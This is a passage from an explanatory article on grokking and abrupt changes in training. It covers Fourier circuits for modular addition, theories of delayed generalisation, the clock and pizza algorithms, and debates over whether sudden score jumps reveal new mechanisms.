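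After finding the algorithm, the researchers used it to trace how grokking happened. They knew which frequencies the final network relied on, so they measured those frequencies at earlier checkpoints and found the algorithm taking shape thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped.

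## Why does generalisation come late and look sudden?

Training loss can't show whether a network has memorised its sums or learned to add, because both solutions get the training sums right. Test loss is also a poor guide, because midway through training the network's output mixes the two solutions, and on an unseen sum the memorised part can outweigh the algorithm's correct answer. Nanda and colleagues could separate the two solutions because they knew which frequencies the finished network used.

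### Two losses for two solutions

They measured the loss at each checkpoint after removing frequencies from the logits, as they did for the finished network.

Restricted loss is calculated from only part of the network's output: a constant and the waves cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do if it used only the algorithm. If restricted loss is falling while test loss is still high, the network is learning the algorithm, but the rest of its output is masking it.

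Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers don't follow any particular wave, so they should involve many frequencies and survive the removal of a few, but the algorithm can't work without the key frequencies. A network that only memorises therefore has an excluded loss close to its training loss. As the network comes to depend on the algorithm, excluded loss rises, even if its answers to the training sums never change.

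In the main network, these measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both. By epoch 9,400 the network had a working algorithm alongside its memorised answers. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped as they disappeared.

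A gradual change inside the network can produce a jump in accuracy. Suppose on some unseen sum the algorithm adds g to the logit of the right answer, while the memorised part adds m to the logit of a wrong one. If g rises from 4 to 6 while m falls from 6 to 4, the network's answer switches from wrong to right when g exceeds m. All the unseen sums rely on the same waves, so many of the answers switch at about the same time.

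This isn't the whole explanation, because test loss has no such threshold and also drops suddenly. The restricted loss curve also bends at the start of cleanup. The algorithm developed for thousands of epochs before the jump, but not at a constant rate.

### Can anyone forecast the jump?

Nobody can compute restricted or excluded loss during a first training run, because the key frequencies come from the finished network and differ from seed to seed. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards, but they acknowledge that they could not predict when it would happen. If the algorithm for a task were unknown, researchers would have no list of frequencies to keep or delete.

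Some measures assume less about the solution a network will learn. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) measures the share of waves in a weight matrix that are more than half as strong as the strongest one. This share falls as networks generalise on modular addition, whichever frequencies they use. But networks that learn multiplication use all the frequencies, with stronger cosines than sines, so the researchers needed a second measure that compares sines with cosines. Choosing between the measures still requires some idea of what the solution looks like.

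*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) ran a more general test, training 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. It examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window fixed before the runs. In this window, training loss varied by less than 8% and the networks answered every training sum correctly, yet their accuracy on held-out sums rose from zero to above 90%. At each checkpoint, the study also fitted a separate output layer to the network's hidden features, using only the training sums. This layer reached 90% on the held-out sums more than 3,000 updates before the network did.

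The hidden features could therefore support generalisation well before the network used them, and finding this out didn't require knowing about Fourier waves. However, the networks were trained with an unusual rule that moves the weights a fixed distance at every update before weight decay, however small the gradient. Refitting the layer also doesn't show how long the network itself will take to use the features.

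Attempts to predict when a model will generalise have had mixed results. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a formula based on one internal measure explained 54% of the variation in the time remaining before generalisation, and gave usable warning about 12,000 steps ahead on average. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method for forecasting individual runs, but reports that one indicator that needed no labels failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

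### Does the solution with smaller weights win?

The three phases describe what happened in the network without fully explaining why the general solution won, or why it took so long. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer based on weight decay. Their networks minimise

L_total = L + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Once a network fits its training data, it can still lower L by making its logits larger, but this normally takes larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large logits from smaller weights. Training should eventually shift weight from an inefficient memorising circuit to an efficient general one.

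The delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. The Google DeepMind team tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits, each with a strength equal to the product of two trainable numbers. Both strengths started at zero, but one of the general circuit's numbers started much smaller than its counterpart in the memorising circuit, so the general circuit grew more slowly. Grokking occurred when the general circuit was more efficient but slower. If both circuits grew at the same speed, there was no delay, and if the general circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell.

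The theory predicts that memorising is more efficient than the general algorithm below some critical dataset size. A memorising circuit has to store every additional sum, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, whereas the general algorithm already handles the new sums and needs no extra weight.

To check the first part, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, but the others didn't. Efficiency also varied a lot between seeds, perhaps because some key frequencies are more efficient than others.

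They then tried to make a network lose its ability to generalise, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on only part of it. When the remaining data was below a threshold size, accuracy on the removed sums collapsed almost to zero. As the theory predicts, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

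This is strong evidence for the theory. Neural networks often forget old tasks when they train on new ones, but these networks received no new examples. They had already learned a perfect algorithm and switched to memorising once that became more efficient.

Near the critical size, both circuits might also contribute to the model's answers. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, or 12–16% of the table. In at least six, test accuracy rose late but ended at a middling level, including one at 83%. This is weaker support, since the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, and the researchers suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

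The theory doesn't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn. It also depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their account incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may have a similar tendency towards efficient solutions.

### Late generalisation while the weights grow

Shrinking weights cannot explain every case of late generalisation. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network still generalised late, even though its weights grew throughout training.

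Their explanation is that the network changes its way of learning. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little from their starting values w₀ that the network's output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) depends on the input but stays fixed during training, so the network can only combine its initial features. Those random features may be enough to fit the training sums but not to generalise. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features, so the network can learn ones that suit the task.

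If this is right, anything that keeps a network lazy for longer should lengthen the delay. The Harvard team tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights produce large changes in the output, so the network can fit its training data before its features have changed much. Lowering α forces the weights to move further, and as the team lowered it, the delay gradually disappeared in several settings, including the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. At α = 0.15, the transformer's test curve almost coincided with its training curve.

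This also explains why earlier researchers linked large initial weights to grokking, since such weights make a network lazier. The team removed the delay on a handwritten-digit task by changing α without changing the initial weights.

The transformer experiment is less decisive about weight decay because it kept AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that normally includes it. The experiment shows that the output scale α controls the delay in that network, but not that weight decay is unnecessary there. With cross-entropy, the loss used in these transformers, α can also matter for another reason. Changing it changes how confident the network is for a given set of weights, which affects how quickly the loss approaches zero.

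### When the loss rounds to zero

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Write m for the lead of the right answer's logit over all the others combined. The loss on one example is then

ln(1 + e^(−m))

which falls towards zero as m grows but never reaches it. A computer, however, stores numbers with limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format, once m passes about 16.6, adding e^(−m) to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient that should raise the right answer's logit.

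In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse and argue that it prevents grokking in networks without weight decay. They found that some networks with enough training data began to generalise without weight decay, then stopped improving when the collapse began. Using 64-bit numbers for the softmax postponed the collapse, and test accuracy rose further. With less data, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved, so the networks looked as if they couldn't generalise without weight decay.

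Networks reach this point because they have an easy way to lower the loss after memorising. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c^L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x)

Doubling the weights of a three-layer network makes every logit eight times as large. The network gives the same answers with more confidence, so the loss falls without the network learning anything new. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, gradients pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights.

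They tested the explanation with two changes to training. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. With StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table modulo 113 generalised late without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. The second removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so that training can't lower the loss just by scaling them up. With this change, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorising the training data.

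StableMax doesn't isolate the rounding error, though, because it also changes the loss that the network minimises. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks exponentially as m grows even in exact arithmetic, so better precision alone would hardly reduce this slowdown. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10^100 steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

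In October 2026, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provided a cleaner test by rewriting the calculation so that it never adds e^(−m) directly to 1. The loss is mathematically unchanged, but the gradient no longer disappears when m reaches 16.6. In networks trained without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97, test accuracy with the standard calculation climbed to 61%, then crashed to 23% around step 1,250, when m reached 16.6. With the corrected calculation, it kept climbing to 85%. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the correction made all five runs generalise sooner and raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100%.

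So the rounding error harms generalisation, and can do so even in networks with weight decay. Those networks had largely generalised anyway, so the error worsened their delay but didn't cause it.

The same error explains the repeated spikes in training loss that Vimal Thilak and colleagues noticed in 2022 in networks trained for a long time without weight decay. They called the spikes slingshots and found that jumps in test accuracy accompanied them. Liu, Cao and colleagues removed the spikes just by calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. They traced the spikes to Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. When the gradients almost vanish, this estimate becomes tiny. If some examples then fall back below the limit, their gradients return and Adam takes an enormous step.

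Whether the spikes appear can depend on ε, a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Barron and colleagues showed that, with weight decay, m settles near ln(1/ε). The default ε of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4, just above the limit. Raising ε to 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1, and the standard calculation then settles without spikes.

### How frequencies compete inside a neuron

None of these theories explains how random weights turn into waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026), by Jianliang He and colleagues at Yale, explains this for a network with one hidden layer. It analyses how such a network learns its frequencies and how that learning unfolds when the network groks.

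Any list of random weights is a sum of waves at every frequency. In a given neuron, suppose that the wave at frequency k has strength r and phase φ in the input weights, and strength s and phase ψ in the output weights:

input weight for number j: r cos(w_k j + φ)

output weight for answer j: s cos(w_k j + ψ)

If the neuron squares its input, multiplying out the waves shows that this frequency's average contribution to the right answer is proportional to

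r²s cos(2φ − ψ)

Training increases this quantity by shifting the phases until ψ equals 2φ, where the cosine is 1, and by increasing the strengths r and s. How fast each strength grows depends on the product of the current strengths, so a frequency that starts slightly ahead increases its lead.

In a simplified version with a single strength m that grows at the rate m², a small initial lead can become large. If one frequency starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, then after 99 units of time the first has reached 1.00 and the second only 0.083, so an 11% lead has grown to a factor of twelve. The initial phases also matter, because a frequency whose phases start far out of line grows slowly until they turn.

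The Yale team proved that, within each neuron, the frequency with the largest starting strength and best-aligned phases comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. It may also explain why networks with different seeds can end up with different key frequencies. In a wide enough network, however, every frequency dominates in some neurons, unlike in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed.

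As in Gromov's handwritten solution, most of the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons' outputs, but the sum still boosts two wrong answers. For 5 + 4 modulo 23, 10 (5 + 5) and 8 (4 + 4) each get half the boost that the right answer, 9, gets. The network can still answer with near certainty by scaling up all its logits.

The team then trained a network with weight decay on 75% of the addition table modulo 23. It first memorised the sums that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its accuracy on training sums that appeared in only one order fell to zero before it memorised those too. At this stage, each neuron had a leading frequency, but its other frequencies were still growing.

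Next, weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies while the leading one kept growing, and test loss dropped sharply. The weights as a whole were still getting larger. From about step 10,000, weight decay became the main influence and slowly pushed test accuracy towards 100%.

By contrast, Nanda and colleagues saw the sum of squared weights start falling as soon as memorisation ended. In the Yale network, the memorised solution was already a noisy version of the Fourier one, so removing the noise produced the algorithm. Describing memorisation and generalisation as two separate circuits, one replacing the other, may therefore be too simple for some networks.

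The proofs about competition concern early training from small weights, mostly with squaring neurons and the complete table. The account of grokking is less secure because it relies on measurements of a trained network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that the Yale analysis requires prior knowledge of the Fourier circuit. Its own analysis of two-layer networks does not require this knowledge, and in it weight decay acts as a threshold that determines whether Fourier structure forms.

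### What depends on the architecture, optimiser or loss?

The explanations agree that a network can fit its training data using features or circuits that don't generalise, and that it can keep changing after its training accuracy stops improving. They also agree that useful structure develops before test accuracy is high, and that the delay occurs only with an intermediate amount of training data.

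Weight decay is necessary for grokking in some set-ups but not in others. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) repeated the modular addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues with five optimisers and three seeds each. With weight decay, all 15 runs generalised, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. Without it, none did, and test accuracy never rose above 27%. Some of the runs without weight decay had the largest loss spikes in the study, so spikes alone weren't enough to produce grokking.

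Kumar and colleagues got late generalisation without weight decay, but they trained a shallow network on most of the table and used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error penalises logits that overshoot their target, so the network can't keep lowering it by scaling up all its logits. Prieto and colleagues found that deeper networks still failed to generalise in the same settings.

Where weight decay does drive the change, it can also set the pace. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the slow part of learning proceeds at a rate of approximately

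ηλ / (1 − β)

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and β the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Doubling the weight decay roughly halves the delay in this model.

More weight decay isn't always better, though. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with squared error, varying only the learning rate and weight decay. Some runs memorised without generalising, some grokked, some fitted the training data and then lost that fit, and some never fitted it. Weight decay was about 0.00012 in one run that grokked, and about ten times as strong in one that lost its fit, which also had a somewhat lower learning rate.

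The delay can also depend on how the numbers are encoded. The usual inputs have a separate entry for every number. When Prieto and colleagues replaced them with random 14-digit binary codes, which made the sums harder to memorise, training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay. Modular addition alone therefore does not cause the delay.

These theories partly answer different questions. Circuit efficiency explains why a network with weight decay ends up with the general solution, the change from lazy to rich learning explains why useful features can appear late, and softmax collapse explains why some networks stop before they reach the general solution. All three could operate in one transformer. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can hide different causes, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking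 in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), reviewing earlier work, concludes that nobody has yet unified the explanations. Researchers have to change the weight decay, output scale or numerical precision and see whether the delay changes to find out which cause matters in a particular network.

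## How reliable is a sudden change as a sign of a new mechanism?

Researchers found detailed mechanisms behind the sudden gain in in-context learning and the late jump in grokking, but these two cases don't establish that a jump is a reliable sign of a new mechanism. The way researchers calculate a score can create a jump by itself. Even a real jump may not show which mechanism a network has learned, and some mechanisms form without a visible jump.

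### Scores that create jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known case against trusting sudden jumps. It is about emergent abilities, which small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. These jumps appear across models of different sizes, not during the training of one model, but the argument applies equally well to training curves.

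Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

exact match ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

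The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Exact match barely changes at first, then jumps from 11% to 60%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one answer in 1,000 completely right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model had above-chance exact-match accuracy.

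They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there. BIG-Bench also has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and results for about ten model families, so a few combinations could easily show a jump by chance. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. But when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

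They don't claim that language models never gain abilities suddenly, and they acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent. Their arithmetic tests also used only four model sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so the curve could look smooth even if performance changed abruptly between those sizes.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found changes that remained under a different score. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared their test results with their training loss. On four difficult tests, including the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the probability that the models gave to the correct choice, which has no cutoff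 between right and wrong, began to rise at the same point. Scores then climbed gradually, so this is better evidence that an ability can start late than that it can arrive all at once.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and treats them as evidence of a genuine reorganisation. Agreement between measures makes it less likely that the jumps are an artefact of one badly chosen score. But many statistics of a model's text will change together if the model starts writing differently, whatever the internal cause.

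### Do the two main cases survive?

The objection about scores does little to weaken the induction result. The bump appears in the training loss itself, and the in-context learning score is the difference between two average losses. Neither measure has a cutoff that could turn steady progress into a jump.

In grokking, accuracy does have a cutoff, so test loss is the better check. Suppose the right answer's logit rises at a constant rate, from 6 below all the others combined to 6 above them. The loss starts falling at once, from 6.0 to 0.7 by the halfway point, and then levels off. Nanda and colleagues instead saw a long plateau in the loss followed by a sharp drop, which steady growth in the logits can't produce. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine permutations, using 50 different seeds, and found the same late drop in test loss.

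A continuous measure can still mislead if it averages over the wrong things. The in-context learning score did jump, but Şahin and colleagues showed that the jump was mainly a gain in copying, which is narrower than the score's name suggests.

### The clock and the pizza

Even if a network has learned to generalise, its accuracy doesn't show how. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms that place the numbers on circles. They call the Fourier algorithm from the earlier work the clock, because it adds the angles of the two numbers. They call the other algorithm, which works inside the circle, the pizza.

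The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 + 1, 12 + 2 and 8 + 6 all give 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 1 and 7. The first midpoint is at 1, the second is between 1 and the centre, and the third is between 7 and the centre. Every possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the pizza. To find the answer, the network only has to work out which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

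For a circle with frequency k, the midpoint is

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets gives the line's direction and depends only on the sum. The factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre and depends on the difference between the numbers. If this factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. This happens for 8 + 6 if we take the line's angle to be that of the 1.

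The network now has to ignore which side the midpoint is on and double the angle of the line. Absolute values do both, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

A layer that sets negative numbers to zero can easily compute an absolute value, so the pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. The clock algorithm does need that multiplication, and attention helps to supply it. For each possible answer c, the two algorithms give these scores:

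clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is a weakness when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, 4 and 10 are opposite, and so are 5 and 11. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish 4 + 10, which gives 2, from 5 + 11, which gives 4. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

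### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues built two tests from these differences. One, gradient symmetry, compares the effects of slightly changing the first number's embedding and slightly changing the second's. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the effects should be identical. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

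The second test, distance irrelevance, measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among sums with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. A low value means that the logit depends strongly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. The researchers applied both tests to a standard one-layer transformer and to one that always attended equally to every token:

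| | Standard attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |
| Algorithm | Clock | Pizza |

The researchers also reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%, even though the network didn't use the clock algorithm. This makes me more cautious about the looser fits in the original grokking work, where cosines explained only 64–74% of the variance in some networks. The two calculations differ, so those networks may well have used the clock algorithm, but a fit of that size isn't enough to show that they did.

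To see what determines the choice, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention M with constant attention J:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

As α increased, networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock. Wider networks switched at a higher α, probably because a wider network can do more with its MLP layer and needs attention less. All the networks in this comparison had reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so the mechanism changed abruptly between settings of α while final performance stayed the same. Their training curves may have differed in some way, but nobody could have told which algorithm a network had learned just from the eventual rise in its test accuracy.

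These two algorithms don't cover every case either. Some networks seemed to combine them. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later. Many of the networks had unusual attention settings, so the percentages don't describe standard transformers, but they show that networks can solve even a very simple task in many ways.

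### Two circuits, one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these evenly spaced sets is called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both.

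A prime modulus such as 113 doesn't divide into smaller equal parts, so it has no useful cosets. But a neuron with frequency 14 responds almost equally to numbers that are 8 apart, because they are neighbours on its circle. If it responds strongly to the right answer c, it also responds to c − 8 and c + 8, and a little less to c − 16 and c + 16. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets that contain c, and c is the only number that all the neurons strongly support.

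They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and 13 are enough for a modulus of one million. This helps to explain why transformers can manage with so few.

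The researchers tested the theory on networks with one to four layers, including clock and pizza transformers. In most cases they could replace the first layer's neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy, but later layers in transformers often needed more complicated waves. For addition modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce them. The researchers could not explain why networks with one hidden layer use every frequency when each number has its own fixed input, but only a few when the network learns its embeddings.

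*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version of the same idea. Two numbers, each represented on its own circle, correspond to a point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and addition maps that point to a point on a single circle. The paper hypothesizes that clock and pizza networks approximate this map through different intermediate steps.

I think the distinction between them still matters. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method programmers can implement with different data structures to explore a network of connections. For many purposes, knowing the shared method is enough. But predicting which sums will fail after a circle is removed requires knowing whether the network adds angles or averages points, so a mechanistic account has to include those steps.

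### Matrices or cosets?

Researchers have also disagreed about how networks combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying one after another always gives one of the same 120. They form a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a standard version of the task, in which a network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and is tested on the other 8,640. Every permutation appears in training, and only the pairings are new, so a network that generalises must have learned the rule, though it could represent that rule in more than one way.

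Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent each permutation a as a matrix ρ(a), and that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

For each possible answer c, the network then multiplies ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹) and adds up the diagonal entries of the product, which gives tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)). This total is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the special case of modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), the same wave as in the Fourier algorithm.

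In their main network, two of these matrix representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the output cut the test loss by 70%. The researchers also recovered the product ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons' activations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same task. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team used identical training conditions but found circuits based on cosets, refuting the claim that networks universally use the matrix algorithm.

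A simple case shows how cosets could help. Suppose b moves object 5 to position 2, and a then moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4. Object 5 ends up in position 4, wherever the other objects go. The 24 permutations that put object 5 in position 4 form a coset. If a network computes a few facts like this one, only one permutation will fit them all.

McCracken and colleagues aren't neutral judges of this dispute, since their own theory generalises cosets. Still, the dispute is a reason to be cautious about what a good fit establishes. The matrix account predicts the logits well and has support from inside the network, yet another team interpreted the same kind of network differently. The late jump in test accuracy can't decide between the two accounts, because both describe a network that has learned the rule.

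### Grokking in other kinds of model

The Fourier algorithm does appear in very different networks. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, and this one has no attention heads. The network's embeddings, internal states and output weights all used the same six frequencies, and its final state closely matched waves in a + b. In other runs, trained on 30–70% of the addition table, the number of frequencies varied from six to eight.

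Removing frequencies from the output layer also showed that a network can be damaged with little or no loss of accuracy. With any one of the six removed, the network still got at least 99.4% of sums right. When Rangamani removed them one after another, accuracy was still 100% with two gone, then fell to 87.3% with three, 28.3% with four and 6.2% with five. Each step removed one frequency, but most of the fall came after the third. The network may have run out of spare frequencies by then, so the accuracies alone don't show that the fourth frequency did something special.

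Grokking doesn't require a neural network. *Emergence in Non-Neural Models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) studied it in models that use the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which directions in the input most affect the output. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* notes that these models learn modular arithmetic without backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients in a neural network. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not evidence for an attention head or any other part that only neural networks have.

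### Progress behind a flat curve

A mechanism can also develop for a long time before any score improves. Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using a task called sparse parity. A network has to determine whether a few particular positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd or even number of 1s, without being given the positions.

Suppose that three positions matter and each bit is random. Knowing two of the bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. A network that has found two of the positions still does no better than guessing, so its accuracy doesn't show its progress. Chughtai and colleagues cite this work, along with the study by Nanda and colleagues, as evidence that networks make continuous progress towards an algorithm that generalises, and that researchers can track it with continuous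 measures.

The permutation network has a similar gap. Its first useful representation appeared around epoch 250 and its second around epoch 50,000. The first encodes only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. This rules out half of the 120 possible answers, so by itself it could raise accuracy from 1 in 120 to at most 1 in 60. Part of the final mechanism was therefore in place nearly 50,000 epochs before the rest, but it could have had little effect on accuracy.

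### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Language models learn many things at once, and their overall loss mostly falls smoothly. Nanda and Lieberum conjectured in 2022 that this smooth curve may be the sum of many small phase changes. Michaud and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2023, the quantisation model of neural scaling. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, models learn separate units of capability that may each appear abruptly, but the units occur at different frequencies in the data, so the total loss can still fall smoothly.

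Suppose a model learns 1,000 abilities that each lower the loss by the same small amount. Each takes 1% of training to learn, and their starting times are spread evenly. At almost any moment, the model is learning about ten of them, so the total loss falls in nearly a straight line and no single ability's arrival is visible. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that the lack of a bump in the loss is not evidence that nothing changed abruptly. Induction makes a visible bump, probably because repeated text is so common that one mechanism affects a large share of predictions.

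Kangaslahti and colleagues (2025) looked for these hidden breakthroughs by splitting up the loss. They followed individual examples and also separated the effects of moving the weights in different directions. The reason for the second step is easiest to see for a small change in the weights, Δθ, which changes the loss on example x by approximately

Δℓ_x ≈ ∇ℓ_x · Δθ

If Δθ is a sum of movements in several directions, the change in loss is also a sum, with one term for each direction. One term may fall sharply while others rise or drift and hide it. POLCA separates the loss on each example in this way, then groups examples whose separated losses follow similar paths. Barez and colleagues report that these groups corresponded to concepts the model learned abruptly at identifiable times, although the overall loss curve showed no sign of these changes.

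This is good support for the conjecture, but it doesn't show that every smooth stretch of training consists of small jumps. With enough directions and groups to choose from, an analyst will find some sharp drops by chance. A group of examples that improve together gives researchers a behaviour to explain, much as the original bump did, but it isn't itself a circuit.

Conversely, gradual changes in the parts can add up to a sudden change in the whole. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually became induction heads, and their largely additive contributions produced a sharp overall transition. Someone looking only for a head that changed as suddenly as the whole might not find one.

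### Runs with different seeds

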